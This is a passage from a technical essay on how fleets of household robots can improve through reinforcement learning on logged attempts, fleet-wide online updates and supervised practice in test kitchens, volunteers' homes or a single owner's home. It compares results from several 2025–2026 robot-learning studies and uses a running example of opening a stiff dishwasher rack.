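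To judge a movement, the software compares the value before it with the value 50 steps, or one second, later:

advantage = rewards during those 50 steps + value afterwards − value before

If the advantage exceeds a threshold, the software adds "Advantage: positive" to the policy's input for that example; otherwise it adds "Advantage: negative". The policy trains on both kinds of example and so learns what good and bad movements look like. When the robot is in use, the policy's input always contains "Advantage: positive". The mathematics is the same as in PrefPI, except that examples labeled positive take the place of the attempts a user picked.

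The team usually sets the threshold so that about 40% of the new rollout data is labeled positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the policy was already reliable but slow, the team lowered the share to 10%. Human corrections always count as positive. Every round starts from the original pretrained model because this helped avoid drift over several rounds.

The team compared the final model with one that had trained on demonstrations of the task but not yet on its own attempts.

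| Task and time limit | Attempts collected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts, 200 seconds | 300 autonomous per round, two rounds | Over 90% success after one round; 50% more items per hour after two |
| Fold varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts, 500 seconds | 450 autonomous, 287 with corrections | More than twice as many per hour; about half as many failures; success below 90% |
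| Make a double espresso, 200 seconds | 414 autonomous, 429 with corrections | More than twice as many per hour; about half as many failures; success above 90% |
| Fold, label and stack a box, 600 seconds | 600 autonomous and 360 with interventions per round, two rounds | Twice as many per hour after two rounds; about 90% success at folding and labelling |

Box assembly became slower after the first round and then improved in the second, so a manufacturer has to compare every new policy with the old one. Amin and colleagues also tried weighted imitation, the final step of implicit Q-learning, on the T-shirt data. The resulting policy succeeded reasonably often but was much slower than RECAP's.

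In another experiment, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, this improvement came from reinforcement learning without interventions, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment. The result is good evidence that retraining can remove a specific fault, but weaker evidence that it can do so without human corrections.

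None of these measurements comes from a home. The team used a two-armed robot at a fixed station, and the boxes were for a real factory. For homes, the paper describes a demonstration in which the robot folded unfamiliar laundry (50 items, according to Physical Intelligence) in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. In the abstract of the peer-reviewed version, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) mention "real homes", in the plural, but they don't report a success rate for a home or compare the robot's performance there with that of the earlier policy. The demonstration makes it plausible that central retraining carries over to an unfamiliar home, but a manufacturer would still have to measure how well.

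RECAP works in batches. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) criticise this cycle in *Learning while Deploying* because it adapts slowly to new conditions, but the pause between batches gives a home-robot manufacturer time to review a policy before customers receive it.

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, extended the idea of labelling bad data. People rated recordings from 1 to 5 for quality and marked mistakes, and the model received these labels during training, along with the length of each attempt. When the model was used, its prompt specified quality 5, no mistakes and a fast time. The team then trained eight models on laundry folding, using the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of the recordings, with and without the labels. The model kept improving as the dataset grew if it had the labels, but adding poorer recordings without them could make it worse. A manufacturer with good labels can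 therefore keep most of its recordings, while one without them has to decide which to discard.

### What the three-grip log supports

If the robots used A and B on similar racks, the manufacturer should move to B. The low end of B's interval, 91.5%, is above the high end of A's, 90.6%. At B's observed rate, 10,000 pulls would produce about 300 failures, compared with about 1,000 at A's. The estimate of B's rate is still rough, but if the new policy uses B everywhere, its first full day will add 10,000 attempts.

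Whether training switches the policy from A to B depends on the settings. With weighted imitation, the share of pulls that use B is 1/(1 + 99 × exp(−0.07β)), which is 2% at β = 10 and 92% at β = 100. With RECAP's usual threshold, the policy would still use A nearly all the time. When 40% of all attempts are labeled positive, B makes up at most 2.5% of the positive examples, even if every B attempt gets a positive label. B would spread only over several rounds or with a stricter threshold.

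Stronger settings also make lucky results more harmful. A grip that succeeds in both of its two attempts has an observed success rate of 100%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 34% to 100%. Engineers can guard against this by requiring a minimum number of attempts or by ranking grips by the lower end of their intervals.

There is no evidence about C. It might open every stiff rack, or it might pull the rack off its runners. To find out, a person has to demonstrate C or a robot has to try it, because neither more records of A and B nor a better algorithm would provide that evidence.

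### How logs mislead

A large log can still have gaps in coverage. Suppose 9,000 of A's pulls were on smooth racks, where it succeeded 97% of the time, and 900 were on stiff racks, where it succeeded 20% of the time. That makes 8,910 successes, the same 90% as before. If the robots used B only on smooth racks, then B is no better than A there, and nobody knows how it would do on stiff ones. Before acting on any average, engineers should count the attempts for each combination of grip and rack type and look for empty cells. They should then check whether the new policy would often use a grip in conditions where the log has few examples of it.

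Wrong outcome labels distort the success rates of rare actions most. If seven of B's 97 recorded successes were really failures, its true count is 90 out of 100 and its lead over A disappears. The same seven errors would hardly change A's rate. A camera might record a success because the rack looks open, even though the rack has stopped just short of the position the robot needs. A recorded success is suspect if the robot repeats the pull a few seconds later or the owner rearranges the load. A second person can relabel a random sample of each grip's records, since a sample of the whole log would contain almost no examples of B.

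Training on fleet data can also favor common homes over unusual ones. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 homes have stiff racks, and a new policy gains one percentage point in ordinary homes but loses 40 in those 50. The fleet average still rises by about 0.8 points. Engineers will see the loss only if they report results by type of home, and they can reduce it by training on the rare recordings more often. When Ai and colleagues removed the fifth of their data with the most varied tasks, the model did substantially worse on unfamiliar tasks than when they removed a random fifth. Untidy recordings from unusual homes may therefore be worth keeping.

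The last problem is that a policy can learn operators' habits as if they were part of the task. For example, remote operators might always put mugs on the bottom rack because that is quicker with their controls. RECAP labels every correction positive, so it would treat this habit as good loading. If pauses or placements vary between operators but success rates do not, they are probably habits. Engineers can also ask the robot to do the opposite of what the log usually shows. Ai and colleagues reversed the usual pattern in their training data by asking robots to put rubbish in the bin for dishes and dishes in the rubbish bin. Earlier models had trouble with this, but π0.7 did much better. The equivalent test for the dishwasher is to ask the robot to put mugs on the top rack.

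### Who would label outcomes in real homes

In the RECAP experiments, human raters judged each attempt on several measures of quality. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tests learning on up to 96 robots and uses RECAP as a baseline. Its operators marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene. A robot in a customer's kitchen would have no staff to judge its attempts or reset the scene.

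Owners know best whether they are satisfied, but their reports would misstate how often the robot succeeds. Suppose it succeeds 90% of the time, and owners report half of all failures but only 5% of successes. The success rate would be 47% among the reports, or 95% if the manufacturer counted silence as success. Owners may also find a chipped glass or a dirty plate hours after the robot has finished.

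The robot can label some steps itself. For example, the position of its hands shows how far the rack moved more reliably than a photograph does. The robot can't as easily measure whether the bowls will come out clean or whether the family likes the arrangement. A trained model could judge these from video, but it may miss the same errors as the policy, so people have to check its labels.

Paid reviewers could watch the recordings if customers agree. At one minute per load, reviewing 10,000 loads a day would take 167 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour days. One person could review a random sample of 200 in less than half a day. The most practical arrangement is for sensors and a trained model to label every load, while reviewers check the random sample and any loads that led to interventions or complaints. The manufacturer should estimate its success rate from the random sample alone,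 because failures are far more common in loads with interventions or complaints than in other loads.

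## Checking whether new trials teach the fleet what logs cannot

Suppose the manufacturer switches all 10,000 robots from grip A, with one hand on the lower rack, to grip B, with both hands. The next day's log contains thousands more pulls with B, along with mistakes that never occurred under the old policy, such as starting a two-handed pull while still holding a plate. But it contains no pulls with grip C, in which the robot lifts the front edge of the rack, because neither policy uses C.

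New trials can therefore add more data, fresher data or the results of exploration. Fresher data come from a recent version of the policy and show that version's mistakes. The fleet's ordinary work supplies the first two after every release, but somebody has to try C to produce evidence about it. If new trials improve a fleet, the manufacturer needs to know which of these additions caused the improvement.

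Two studies from 2026 provide most of the evidence. The Chinese robot maker AgiBot took part in both, and both used its robots, so neither is an independent test.

### Learning While Deploying

Wang and colleagues ran a fleet online loop on 16 two-armed robots, using a single policy for eight tasks. Four of the robots did the four grocery tasks, which involved restocking and tidying shelves, a freezer and an open cooler. The other twelve brewed Gongfu tea, made fruit juice, mixed cocktails or packed shoes, with three robots on each task. Each of these tasks took three to five minutes.

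Training began offline with 652.5 hours of recordings. Demonstrations made up 336.6 hours and attempts by earlier policies another 128. The remaining 187.9 hours were "play", in which people deliberately explored ways the tasks could go wrong. The online stage then repeated four steps:

1. Each robot attempts its task with the latest policy, and an operator takes over if necessary.
2. The robot uploads the whole attempt, which typically reaches the central learner within 41 seconds.
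3. The learner trains on a roughly equal mix of old recordings and new attempts.
4. After every 50 training steps, the learner sends the updated policy to all the robots, which load it between attempts.

This went on for four hours and produced about 60 robot-hours of new data.

The value model is a variation on implicit Q-learning. It also sets its targets from logged actions only, but it doesn't reduce each situation to one number. It predicts how the values of the logged actions are spread over 201 possible levels, then uses a quantile of that distribution as the target. The 0.9 quantile, for example, is the value that 90% of the logged actions do not exceed. The learner chooses the quantile τ for each situation, within fixed limits:

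τ = τ_base − 0.3 × H

H measures how spread out the predicted values are, from 0 if they are all the same to 1 if they are spread evenly over all 201 levels. The learner is more cautious where H is higher, because its predictions are less certain there.

Suppose 80% of the logged pulls on a stiff rack have a value of 0.3 and 20% have a value of 0.9. H is then about 0.09. In the offline stage, where τ_base was 0.6, τ is about 0.57 and the target is 0.3. In the online stage, where τ_base was 0.9, τ is about 0.87 and the target is 0.9, the value of the better pull. At that same τ of 0.87, the expectile in implicit Q-learning would be about 0.68, which is not the value of either pull. By raising τ_base for the online stage, the researchers made the learner more optimistic at the same time as they gave it new data.

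The last component updates the policy, which produces a movement by starting from random noise and refining it in several steps. The Q-function indicates how a small change to the finished movement would raise its predicted value. A method called Q-learning with adjoint matching turns this into a correction for each refinement step. The policy it aims for is

π_new(a | s) ∝ π_demo(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

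where π_demo is the policy trained on demonstrations. The number λ, which the team set to 2, controls how strongly the Q-function can pull the new policy away from π_demo. Weighted imitation can only copy logged movements, whereas this update can favour a movement slightly different from all of them. The Q-function may overrate such a movement, and new trials can reveal the error.

| Method | Experience added to the demonstrations | Average score, grocery tasks | Average score, long tasks |
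|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | None | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| HG-DAgger, which learns from human corrections | About 60 new robot-hours | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| RECAP | About 120 new robot-hours, in two batches | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Learning While Deploying, offline stage only | 316 hours of older attempts and play | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Learning While Deploying, online, with an expectile instead of a quantile | The same 316 hours and about 60 new robot-hours | 0.97 | 0.78 |
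| Learning While Deploying, online | The same 316 hours and about 60 new robot-hours | 0.99 | 0.91 |

Evaluators scored the long tasks step by step, giving 1 point if the robot completed a step cleanly, half a point for a minor flaw or one retry, and 0 for a failure, so the scores are not success rates. If a task had six steps and each succeeded independently with a probability of 0.91, the robot would complete the whole task 57% of the time, compared with 24% if the probability were 0.79. A gain of 12 percentage points per step can therefore make a large difference to a long chore such as loading a dishwasher.

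New trials added almost nothing on the grocery tasks, where the offline stage had already reached 0.97. On the long tasks, their benefit depended heavily on the learning method. With the expectile, the online stage raised the score from 0.72 to 0.78, about what the quantile achieved without new trials. HG-DAgger gained five points over imitation from a similar amount of new experience, but on the tea task its score fell from 0.64 to 0.60. A manufacturer whose policy has stopped improving should therefore try a better method on its existing log before it runs new trials.

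The gain from 0.79 to 0.91 did not come from new trials alone. τ_base also changed, and on long tasks the learner looked ten steps ahead offline but only one step ahead online. The new data also included human corrections, so some of what the policy learned may have come from the operators.

The online robots ran the latest policy, and their actions varied randomly because each movement started from noise. Nothing rewarded them for seeking information, so they did not explore in the strict sense either. The most deliberate exploration was the 187.9 hours of play that people directed before the online stage began.

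### Collective Experience Learning

*Learning from Fleet Experience*, the October study with up to 96 robots, tests whether a fleet can keep improving without new demonstrations or corrections, using an approach called Collective Experience Learning. For each of five tabletop tasks, the researchers first trained a policy on demonstrations and human corrections. The robots then practised for seven to eight hours while operators reset the scenes and marked each attempt as a success or failure.

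The policy imitates only successful attempts. Failures determine which parts of those attempts it practises most, through a process called failure-guided retrieval:

1. After a failure, the software takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from just before the attempt ended.
2. It searches the fleet's successful attempts for stretches that look similar, allowing for differences in speed.
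3. It selects the ten closest matches and adds a second before and after each one.
4. It raises the priority of the movements in those stretches, and training picks movements in proportion to their priority.

After each search, a movement's priority becomes

new priority = 0.88 × old priority + overlap

where the overlap is the share of the movement that lies inside a retrieved stretch, added up over all the stretches. New examples start at 0.5. A movement that lies wholly inside one retrieved stretch every time approaches a priority of 1/(1 − 0.88), or about 8.3. Once the searches stop finding it, its priority halves after five or six updates. The policy therefore practises most where the fleet is currently failing.

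If a robot failed to open the stiff rack, this method would search for successful pulls that began in a similar position, perhaps in another kitchen. It could spread a solution that one robot found by chance. If no robot had opened such a rack, the search could only return pulls on other racks.

The researchers tested each policy 120 times on two robots that had supplied no training data. The table gives the results for the largest fleet used on each task. In RLT, a single robot practises online with human corrections.

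| Task | Robots in the largest fleet | Starting policy | RLT | RECAP | Collective Experience Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrange flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 99.2% |
| Fold a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 88.3% | 91.7% | 98.3% |
| Plug in a charger and unplug a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 75.8% | 82.5% | 97.5% |
| Screw together a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 80.8% | 85.0% | 93.3% |
| Pack a phone box | 96 | 79.2% | 85.0% | 75.0% | 98.3% |
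| Mean | | 81.0% | 85.0% | 85.8% | 97.3% |

The mean failure rate fell from 19.0% to 2.7%. The policies' success rate was also, on average, 16.7 percentage points higher than that of six people who steered the same kind of robot through the tasks. Practice can therefore make a policy better at a task than the people available to demonstrate it. This is the best evidence in either study that a fleet can learn something from its own attempts that it would not learn from demonstrations.

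Collective Experience Learning's lead over RLT and RECAP is harder to interpret. On average, it scored 12.3 points higher than RLT and 11.5 points higher than RECAP, but it had far more data. For the phone box task, its 96 robots made 9,834 attempts, while RECAP trained on 458 new attempts and 978 earlier ones, and RLT's single robot made about 40. RECAP also got only one round of retraining, although its designers use several. However, both RLT and RECAP had new human corrections, which Collective Experience Learning did not have.

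Smaller fleets give a fairer idea of the method's strength. The robots practised for the same time whatever the fleet size, so smaller fleets made fewer attempts.

| Robots practising on the phone box | Success rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 79.2% |
| 4 | 50.8% |
| 8 | 70.8% |
| 16 | 86.7% |
| 32 | 92.5% |
| 64 | 95.0% |
| 96 | 98.3% |

With eight robots, the policy did worse than RECAP, RLT and the starting policy. With 16, it was about level with RLT. On the stool task, success also fell with eight robots, from 81.7% to 75.0%. Each eight-robot decline is small enough to be chance in 120 trials, but the fall to 50.8% with four robots is too large. The researchers suggest that small fleets may not collect enough varied successes to match their failures.

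A large amount of new data doesn't guarantee an improvement. When the researchers switched off failure-guided retrieval for 16 robots on the phone box and trained on all successes equally, the success rate was 64.2%, 15 points below that of the starting policy. This training left out the original demonstrations and corrections, so the policy may have forgotten some of what it had learned from them. A manufacturer that retrains on its robots' own successes should include the older data too.

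### What the comparisons leave open

Neither study compared continual updates with batch retraining while keeping the learning method and the number of new attempts the same. In Learning While Deploying, RECAP had about twice as many new robot-hours as the online loop but lacked the older attempts and the play data. In Collective Experience Learning, RECAP had a small fraction of the loop's attempts. The amount of data, its freshness and the new actions the robots tried all changed together.

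*SOP* (2026), an earlier AgiBot study, comes closer because it holds the learning method constant. It runs both HG-DAgger and RECAP with and without a continual loop in which robots receive updated policies within seconds or tens of seconds. With the loop, success rates often at least doubled, and larger fleets reached a given level of performance sooner, almost in proportion to their size. This is good evidence that such a loop can save time, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of fresher data from the effect of more data.

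*Learning from Fleet Experience* reports the most direct test of freshness, a small experiment in which sixteen robots practised on the phone box. The researchers varied how often the robots received a new policy.

| Training steps between updates | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 75.0% |
| 500 | 86.7% |
| 1,500 | 80.0% |

The most frequent updates gave the worst result, perhaps because each version collected too little experience before the next one replaced it. An interval three times as long as the best one scored 6.7 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance in 120 trials. All these intervals fall within a single day's practice, so a manufacturer can't use the test to estimate how much it would lose by updating its robots every month.

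Batch retraining can also benefit from new trials. In *What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?* (2025), a robot collected attempts with its current policy, then the researchers retrained the policy on those attempts and repeated the cycle. Three rounds raised the success rate on a difficult real-world task by 30%. The method trained a Q-function on the robot's own attempts and used it to improve on an imitation policy. This is only one task, but it shows that a policy can learn from new experience while staying fixed between rounds.

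A manufacturer could separate the three effects by training four policies from the same starting point. The numbers of attempts are hypothetical.

| Policy | New attempts | How the robots make them | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | The learner trains longer on the old log | The effect of extra training alone |
| 2 | 3,000 | With the old policy throughout | Against policy 1: the value of more data |
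| 3 | 3,000, in three batches | With the latest policy after each batch | Against policy 2: the value of fresher data |
| 4 | 3,000, in three batches | As for policy 3, but with untried movements such as grip C in a tenth of the attempts | Against policy 3: the value of exploration |

All four policies need the same learning method, amount of training and rules for human help. The manufacturer would need about 430 test trials per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement in success rate from 90% to 95% at the usual 5% significance level. Here too, it should report results for the stiff racks separately.

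If policy 2 does as well as policy 4, the fleet's ordinary work provides all the data the manufacturer needs. If only policy 4 improves, the robots need to explore, and the manufacturer has to decide where.

### Where the new trials can take place

The AgiBot studies do not show that robots should practise in customers' homes, because both fleets practised under supervision, with staff to reset scenes and label results. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their learning method does not explicitly model safety. In their company's summary of Learning While Deploying, they still expect fleets in homes to become a source of training data, and they describe a kitchen robot that meets a higher counter and a transparent cocktail shaker in its owner's home.

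A home would lack much of what made these experiments work. In the 96-robot run, an average of 65 robots were working at any moment outside the lunch break, and many pauses were for operators to reset the scene. An attempt at packing the phone box produced about 1.58 gigabytes of data, which travelled over a dedicated 30-gigabit line. Uploading it from a home at 20 megabits per second would take more than ten minutes.

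**Company test homes** are the obvious place to start new trials. If, as before, 50 of the 10,000 homes have stiff racks, those homes produce 50 relevant pulls a day. The manufacturer could buy the same model of dishwasher and have one robot pull the rack once a minute, with the rack pushed back after each pull. That would produce 480 pulls in an eight-hour day. Staff can watch for damage, and the trials don't delay any family's dishes.

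Some evidence suggests that results from test homes carry over to real ones. In the π0.5 experiments, the robots did about as well in three real homes as in mock homes. But a test home contains only the difficulties that engineers thought to include, and a policy can adapt too closely to a single set-up. *Learning from Fleet Experience* gives an example from the earlier stage of training, in which people corrected the robots. Corrections from only one robot reduced success on the test robots from 63.3% to 1.7% for the stool and from 15.8% to 0.8% for the charger. Corrections from four robots raised it to 80.0% and 59.2%. The researchers suspect that the policy trained on one robot's corrections had adapted to that robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. A test kitchen should therefore have several robots, operators and dishwashers, and the manufacturer should test the resulting policy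 on others.

**Paid volunteers' homes** have the real wear, clutter and odd layouts that a test kitchen lacks. Staff can still supervise, reset the scene and replace anything that breaks, and the household has agreed to an experiment instead of buying a finished product. Companies can evidently arrange such access, as Figure did for its test in 30 homes. But that test used a fixed policy, so it does not show how much the robots would learn by practising there.

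The choice of volunteers matters more than their number. If 0.5% of homes have stiff racks, a random sample of 100 homes has a 39% chance of including at least one. The manufacturer should use its logs to find homes where robots repeatedly fail to open the rack and invite those households to take part. Robots in this small group could test grip C on stiff racks while the rest of the fleet continued its normal work.

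**Simulators** suit the stiff rack if its resistance can be described with a few numbers. Engineers could estimate the force from logged pulls, then train the policy on simulated racks with a wide range of friction. But the simulator may leave out the cause of the stiffness, such as a bent runner that catches halfway, and the policy would then learn a pull that fails on the real rack despite working on every simulated one.

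**Learned world models** are neural networks trained on recordings of the real world to predict what will happen next, often as video. In January, 1X (2026) described how NEO can use one to plan. The model generates a video of the robot doing a task, and a second network works out the movements that would produce it. When the task was pulling a tissue from a box, generating eight videos and acting on only the best one raised the success rate from 30% to 45%.

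Such a model can help identify which movements are worth testing, but its predictions are not new evidence. If no recording shows grip C on a stiff rack, the model's prediction of the result is a guess, just as a Q-function's would be. 1X found that its generated videos sometimes showed the robot completing a task when the real robot failed, for example by reaching too far or not far enough.

1X hopes that NEO will eventually explore, evaluate its attempts and improve its own policy. The company argues that this can begin once the robot succeeds some of the time at many tasks. 1X has not reported results for such a cycle, and the approach has the same limit as failure-guided retrieval, because a robot that never succeeds has no successes to learn from.

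These places work best together. The manufacturer can reject most bad ideas in a world model or simulator, test the rest on real racks in a test kitchen, and then check whether they still work on old racks in a few volunteers' homes. That would probably be enough for grip C, because other homes have the same dishwasher and the manufacturer can send what it learns to all of them.

A robot needs to run trials in a particular customer's home only when engineers cannot reproduce the problem elsewhere. The family's rack might catch because of a combination of a warped door, a sloping floor and years of limescale that no test kitchen matches. A technician could repair the rack, the family could pull it out themselves, or the robot could practise on it.

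## Letting one robot practise in its own home

Suppose the family's rack catches for reasons that no test kitchen can reproduce, and the family agrees to let the robot practise on it. The robot then has to do the work that operators, labellers and engineers do in a laboratory:

1. Choose a skill to practise.
2. Try a different movement.
3. Judge whether it worked.
4. Put the scene back.
5. Update a small part of the policy.
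6. Stop, or start again.

Researchers have working versions of all six steps, and some have joined them into a loop that runs for hours with little help. None of the experiments below took place in someone's home.

### Choosing what to practise

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, describe FIND, a system that picks from a fixed list of tasks. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, first rules out tasks that are impossible at that moment, since a robot can't practise opening a rack that is already open. Each remaining task gets a weight:

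w = max(ε, 1 − p)

Here p is the task's success rate over the last 20 attempts and ε is a small minimum weight. The robot picks each task with a probability equal to that task's share of the total weight. Suppose it succeeds 50% of the time at opening the lower rack, 80% at placing mugs and 95% at opening the upper rack. The weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05, so two thirds of the practice goes to the lower rack. The minimum ensures that the robot still occasionally tries tasks it has mastered, which shows whether it has become worse at them.

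This rule favours weak skills, but practice can't improve every weak skill. If the robot's fingers are too thick for a certain handle, that task keeps the largest possible weight forever. A learning-progress bonus avoids the trap because it falls to zero when the robot stops improving. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, propose a version that also subtracts the cost of each attempt:

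value of an attempt = G − λ_t × time − λ_d × joint travel − λ_h × calls for help

G is the gain in success rate from the attempt, and each λ is the weight the owner gives to robot time, calls for help or wear. Suppose a minute of robot time counts as much as 0.1 percentage points of success, a call for help counts as much as 5 points, and the owner ignores wear. An attempt at the rack takes a minute, gains 0.5 points and needs help one time in 20, so its value is 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.25 = 0.15. An attempt at stacking glasses also takes a minute and gains 0.6 points, but it needs help one time in five, so its value is 0.6 − 0.1 − 1 = −0.5. A robot that considered only the gain would practise with the glasses. Telrandhe and Sharma have not yet run this rule on a robot.

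### Varying the movement

Once it has a task, the robot needs to vary what it does. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, describe RLT, the single-robot method that served as a baseline in the 96-robot study. A VLA with fixed weights proposes a short movement. A small network called the actor edits the proposal, and random noise varies the result:

movement = μ(x, ã) + noise

Here ã is the VLA's proposal, x describes the current situation and μ is the actor's edited version. Training rewards the actor for staying close to the proposal, so the robot tries variations close to a movement that nearly works.

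That suits a rack that needs a slightly different angle, but it is much less likely to find grip C, the lift-and-pull. Suppose the noise varies the hand's height with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, and the rack comes free only with a lift of 2 cm. The robot would lift that far about once in 30,000 pulls. If a 1 cm lift helped a little, the robot would try one about once in 44 pulls, and training could then build up to higher lifts in stages.

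A curiosity bonus makes larger departures more likely. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for opening a rack, plus a novelty bonus of β/√n, where n is the number of times it has already tried the action and the weight β is 0.2. If it has pulled the rack 100 times and lifted it once, the bonus is 0.02 for pulling and 0.2 for lifting. The robot therefore prefers lifting unless it estimates that lifting is more than 18 percentage points less likely to succeed. Once it has tried lifting 25 times, that margin shrinks to two points.

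Exploration also needs a sensible starting point. In *Continuously Improving Mobile Manipulation with Autonomous Real-World RL*, Mendonca, Panov and colleagues (2024) let four-legged Spot robots practise chores such as moving a chair. When the robots could move their bodies and arms anywhere in the practice area, they made no meaningful progress even over long periods, and an arm could get stuck in the railings or hit a wall. So before each attempt, the researchers had the robot find and approach the relevant object, and grasp it if the task required.

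### Judging the result without a person

FIND takes a photograph before and after each attempt and uses a vision-language model to check whether the task succeeded. Fang and colleagues compared five models and chose OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which matched the human labels on all 100 test pairs and averaged 2.6 seconds per answer. With 100 pairs, the true error rate could still be almost 4%.

Other systems use checks that are each written for a single task. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), AI coding agents wrote these checks from a few minutes of recorded successes and failures. The check for inserting a pin combined the camera image, the gripper's height and an estimate of the force on it. The check for a zip tie compared two camera views, because from a single angle the strap can seem to pass through the head when it doesn't.

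Even a simple check can take several attempts to get right. Telrandhe and Sharma's arm moved a cube between a table and a tray, and their software located the cube in a camera image. Perspective made a cube inside the tray appear to be outside it, a cube in the gripper could appear to be in the tray already, and the arm blocked the camera's view at the moment of release. The researchers had to fix each problem separately.

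Success with the stiff rack is easier to judge than success in most tasks, because the robot can use the position of its hand. It could also push the rack back gently to check whether it is still on its runners.

### Putting the scene back

A robot that practises alone has to either reset the scene after each attempt or find something useful to do in the scene as it left it. Some earlier systems learned a second policy to undo what the first had done. Fang and colleagues argue that a robot able to restore any scene might already have much of the skill it is trying to learn. FIND instead uses four pairs of opposite tasks, such as opening and closing a drawer or hanging up a mug and taking it down, so whatever the robot has just done usually makes another task possible.

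Mendonca and colleagues did something similar by alternating between two goals, so that the robot moved a chair back and forth between two places. For sweeping, one robot swept a paper bag into a marked area and a second carried it back. In ENPIRE, the coding agents wrote reset programs that started the robot just before the hardest step, for example with the pin held over the hole, so it spent less time on parts it could already do.

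A robot practising pulling out a dishwasher rack can reset the task by pushing the rack back in. Loading the whole dishwasher is harder to reset, because the robot would have to take out every dish before trying again, and it cannot undo breaking a glass.

### Updating a small part of the policy

Retraining a whole VLA takes too much computation and too many attempts for an afternoon's practice, so RLT trains only small networks, which need a compact description of the scene. An encoder compresses the VLA's internal representation into a short list of numbers, called the RL token, and a decoder learns to reconstruct the original representation from it. If the reconstruction is accurate, the token has kept most of what the VLA extracted from the images. Training the encoder and decoder requires some demonstrations of the task, so a manufacturer would have to do it before the robot practised.

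The encoder and the VLA then stay fixed while the robot trains the actor and a critic, a small Q-function. The actor learns to produce movements that the critic scores highly, with a penalty for straying from the VLA's proposal. Training sometimes omits that proposal from the actor's input, because the actor would otherwise learn simply to copy it. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reports that the networks are small enough to train on the robot itself, with hundreds of updates per second.

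FIND uses a residual policy, a small network that adds a limited correction to the VLA's movement. The correction starts at zero, so the robot initially behaves exactly as before. The robot then applies a correction only if

Q(corrected movement) − Q(original movement) > δ

where δ is a fixed threshold. Otherwise it uses the original movement. When Fang and colleagues removed this test, the robot improved much less.

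The actor in RLT and the residual in FIND are both adapters, so the manufacturer or owner can switch off a bad one and return to the original policy.

### Deciding when to stop

The robot should stop practising when it has learned the skill, when further practice brings no improvement, or when it reaches a limit on attempts. It also has to check whether the new adapter is better. A good run during practice is weak evidence, because a robot that practises for long enough will probably have a lucky run. Mendonca and colleagues tested their final policies without the random variation used in training, and a home robot could do the same.

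Suppose the robot opened the rack 80% of the time before practice, and it keeps the adapter only if at least 19 of 20 test pulls succeed. An adapter that left the success rate at 80% would pass this test 7% of the time, and one that raised it to 95% would pass 74% of the time. If the adapter fails, the robot goes back to the shared policy.

### What robots have achieved by practising

In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance*, Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a wheeled robot with two arms, which is closer to a household robot than an arm fixed in place. The table compares this robot's practice with that in the other experiments.

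| Study | Robot and tasks | Practice | Human help | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mendonca and colleagues | Spot robots in a fenced area of 6 × 5 metres; moving a chair, standing up a dustpan, sweeping | 8–15 hours per run | Mapping the area and setting up the tasks | About 80% on average, compared with 21% for the simple programmed behaviour that guided learning |
| Fang and colleagues | One arm at a laboratory table; eight tasks with cubes, a drawer and a mug | 456 attempts in a typical six-hour run | 30 rescues in that run | From 55% to 71.9%, averaged over five runs |
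| Xiao and colleagues | Up to eight two-armed laboratory stations; pushing a block, inserting pins, cutting zip ties | About 40 minutes to 5 hours for the two tasks timed | Setting up the resets and success checks | 99%, with up to eight retries |
| Xu and colleagues | Robot arms; screws, zip ties and plugs | Minutes to a few hours | A person labelled every attempt and could correct the robot | From 20% to 65% on the screw task |
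| Gong and colleagues | Wheeled robot with two arms; placing objects and sweeping litter | 25–40 minutes per task | An operator supervised and supplied up to 20% of the data | From 39.2% to 75.0% |

FIND comes closest to a robot practising alone, because its robot chose its own tasks and judged its own attempts. The robot still needed rescuing about every 12 minutes, and its longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. Of the 30 rescues, 21 were needed because the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position, seven because it had left objects that were difficult to separate, and two because an object was out of reach. Practice can't easily remove this dependence on people, because rescues are most common in positions the original policy has rarely encountered.

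ENPIRE's 99% is less impressive than it looks because it counts any success within eight tries. If the tries were independent, a robot that succeeded 44% of the time would reach the same figure. They are not independent, because the robot can respond to what went wrong, and recovering from a mistake is useful in itself. But failed tries can also do harm. If a robot needs eight pulls to open a loaded rack, the seven failed pulls shake the glasses.

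ENPIRE also compares one robot practising alone with eight that shared their findings. The single robot took about five hours on the block-pushing task. The eight took about two hours, but that adds up to about 16 robot-hours. Practising alone is therefore slower but doesn't necessarily waste robot time, unless thousands of robots are separately solving the same problem.

Mendonca and colleagues found the clearest case of exploration producing something new. Their robot learned to stand a long-handled dustpan upright by raising it and dropping it onto its base, a technique nobody had programmed. It succeeded 60% of the time, but this was no clear improvement, since offline reinforcement learning on data from the programmed behaviour also reached about 60% without any further trials. A family might also object to a robot deliberately dropping things in their home.

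### What an attempt costs

Telrandhe and Sharma built a low-cost arm from printed parts and hobby servos to measure how much time, joint movement and human help practice requires. The arm placed a cube in a tray and took it out again, and software logged all three measures for every attempt. The policies stayed fixed, so the experiment does not show what a robot would learn from practice.

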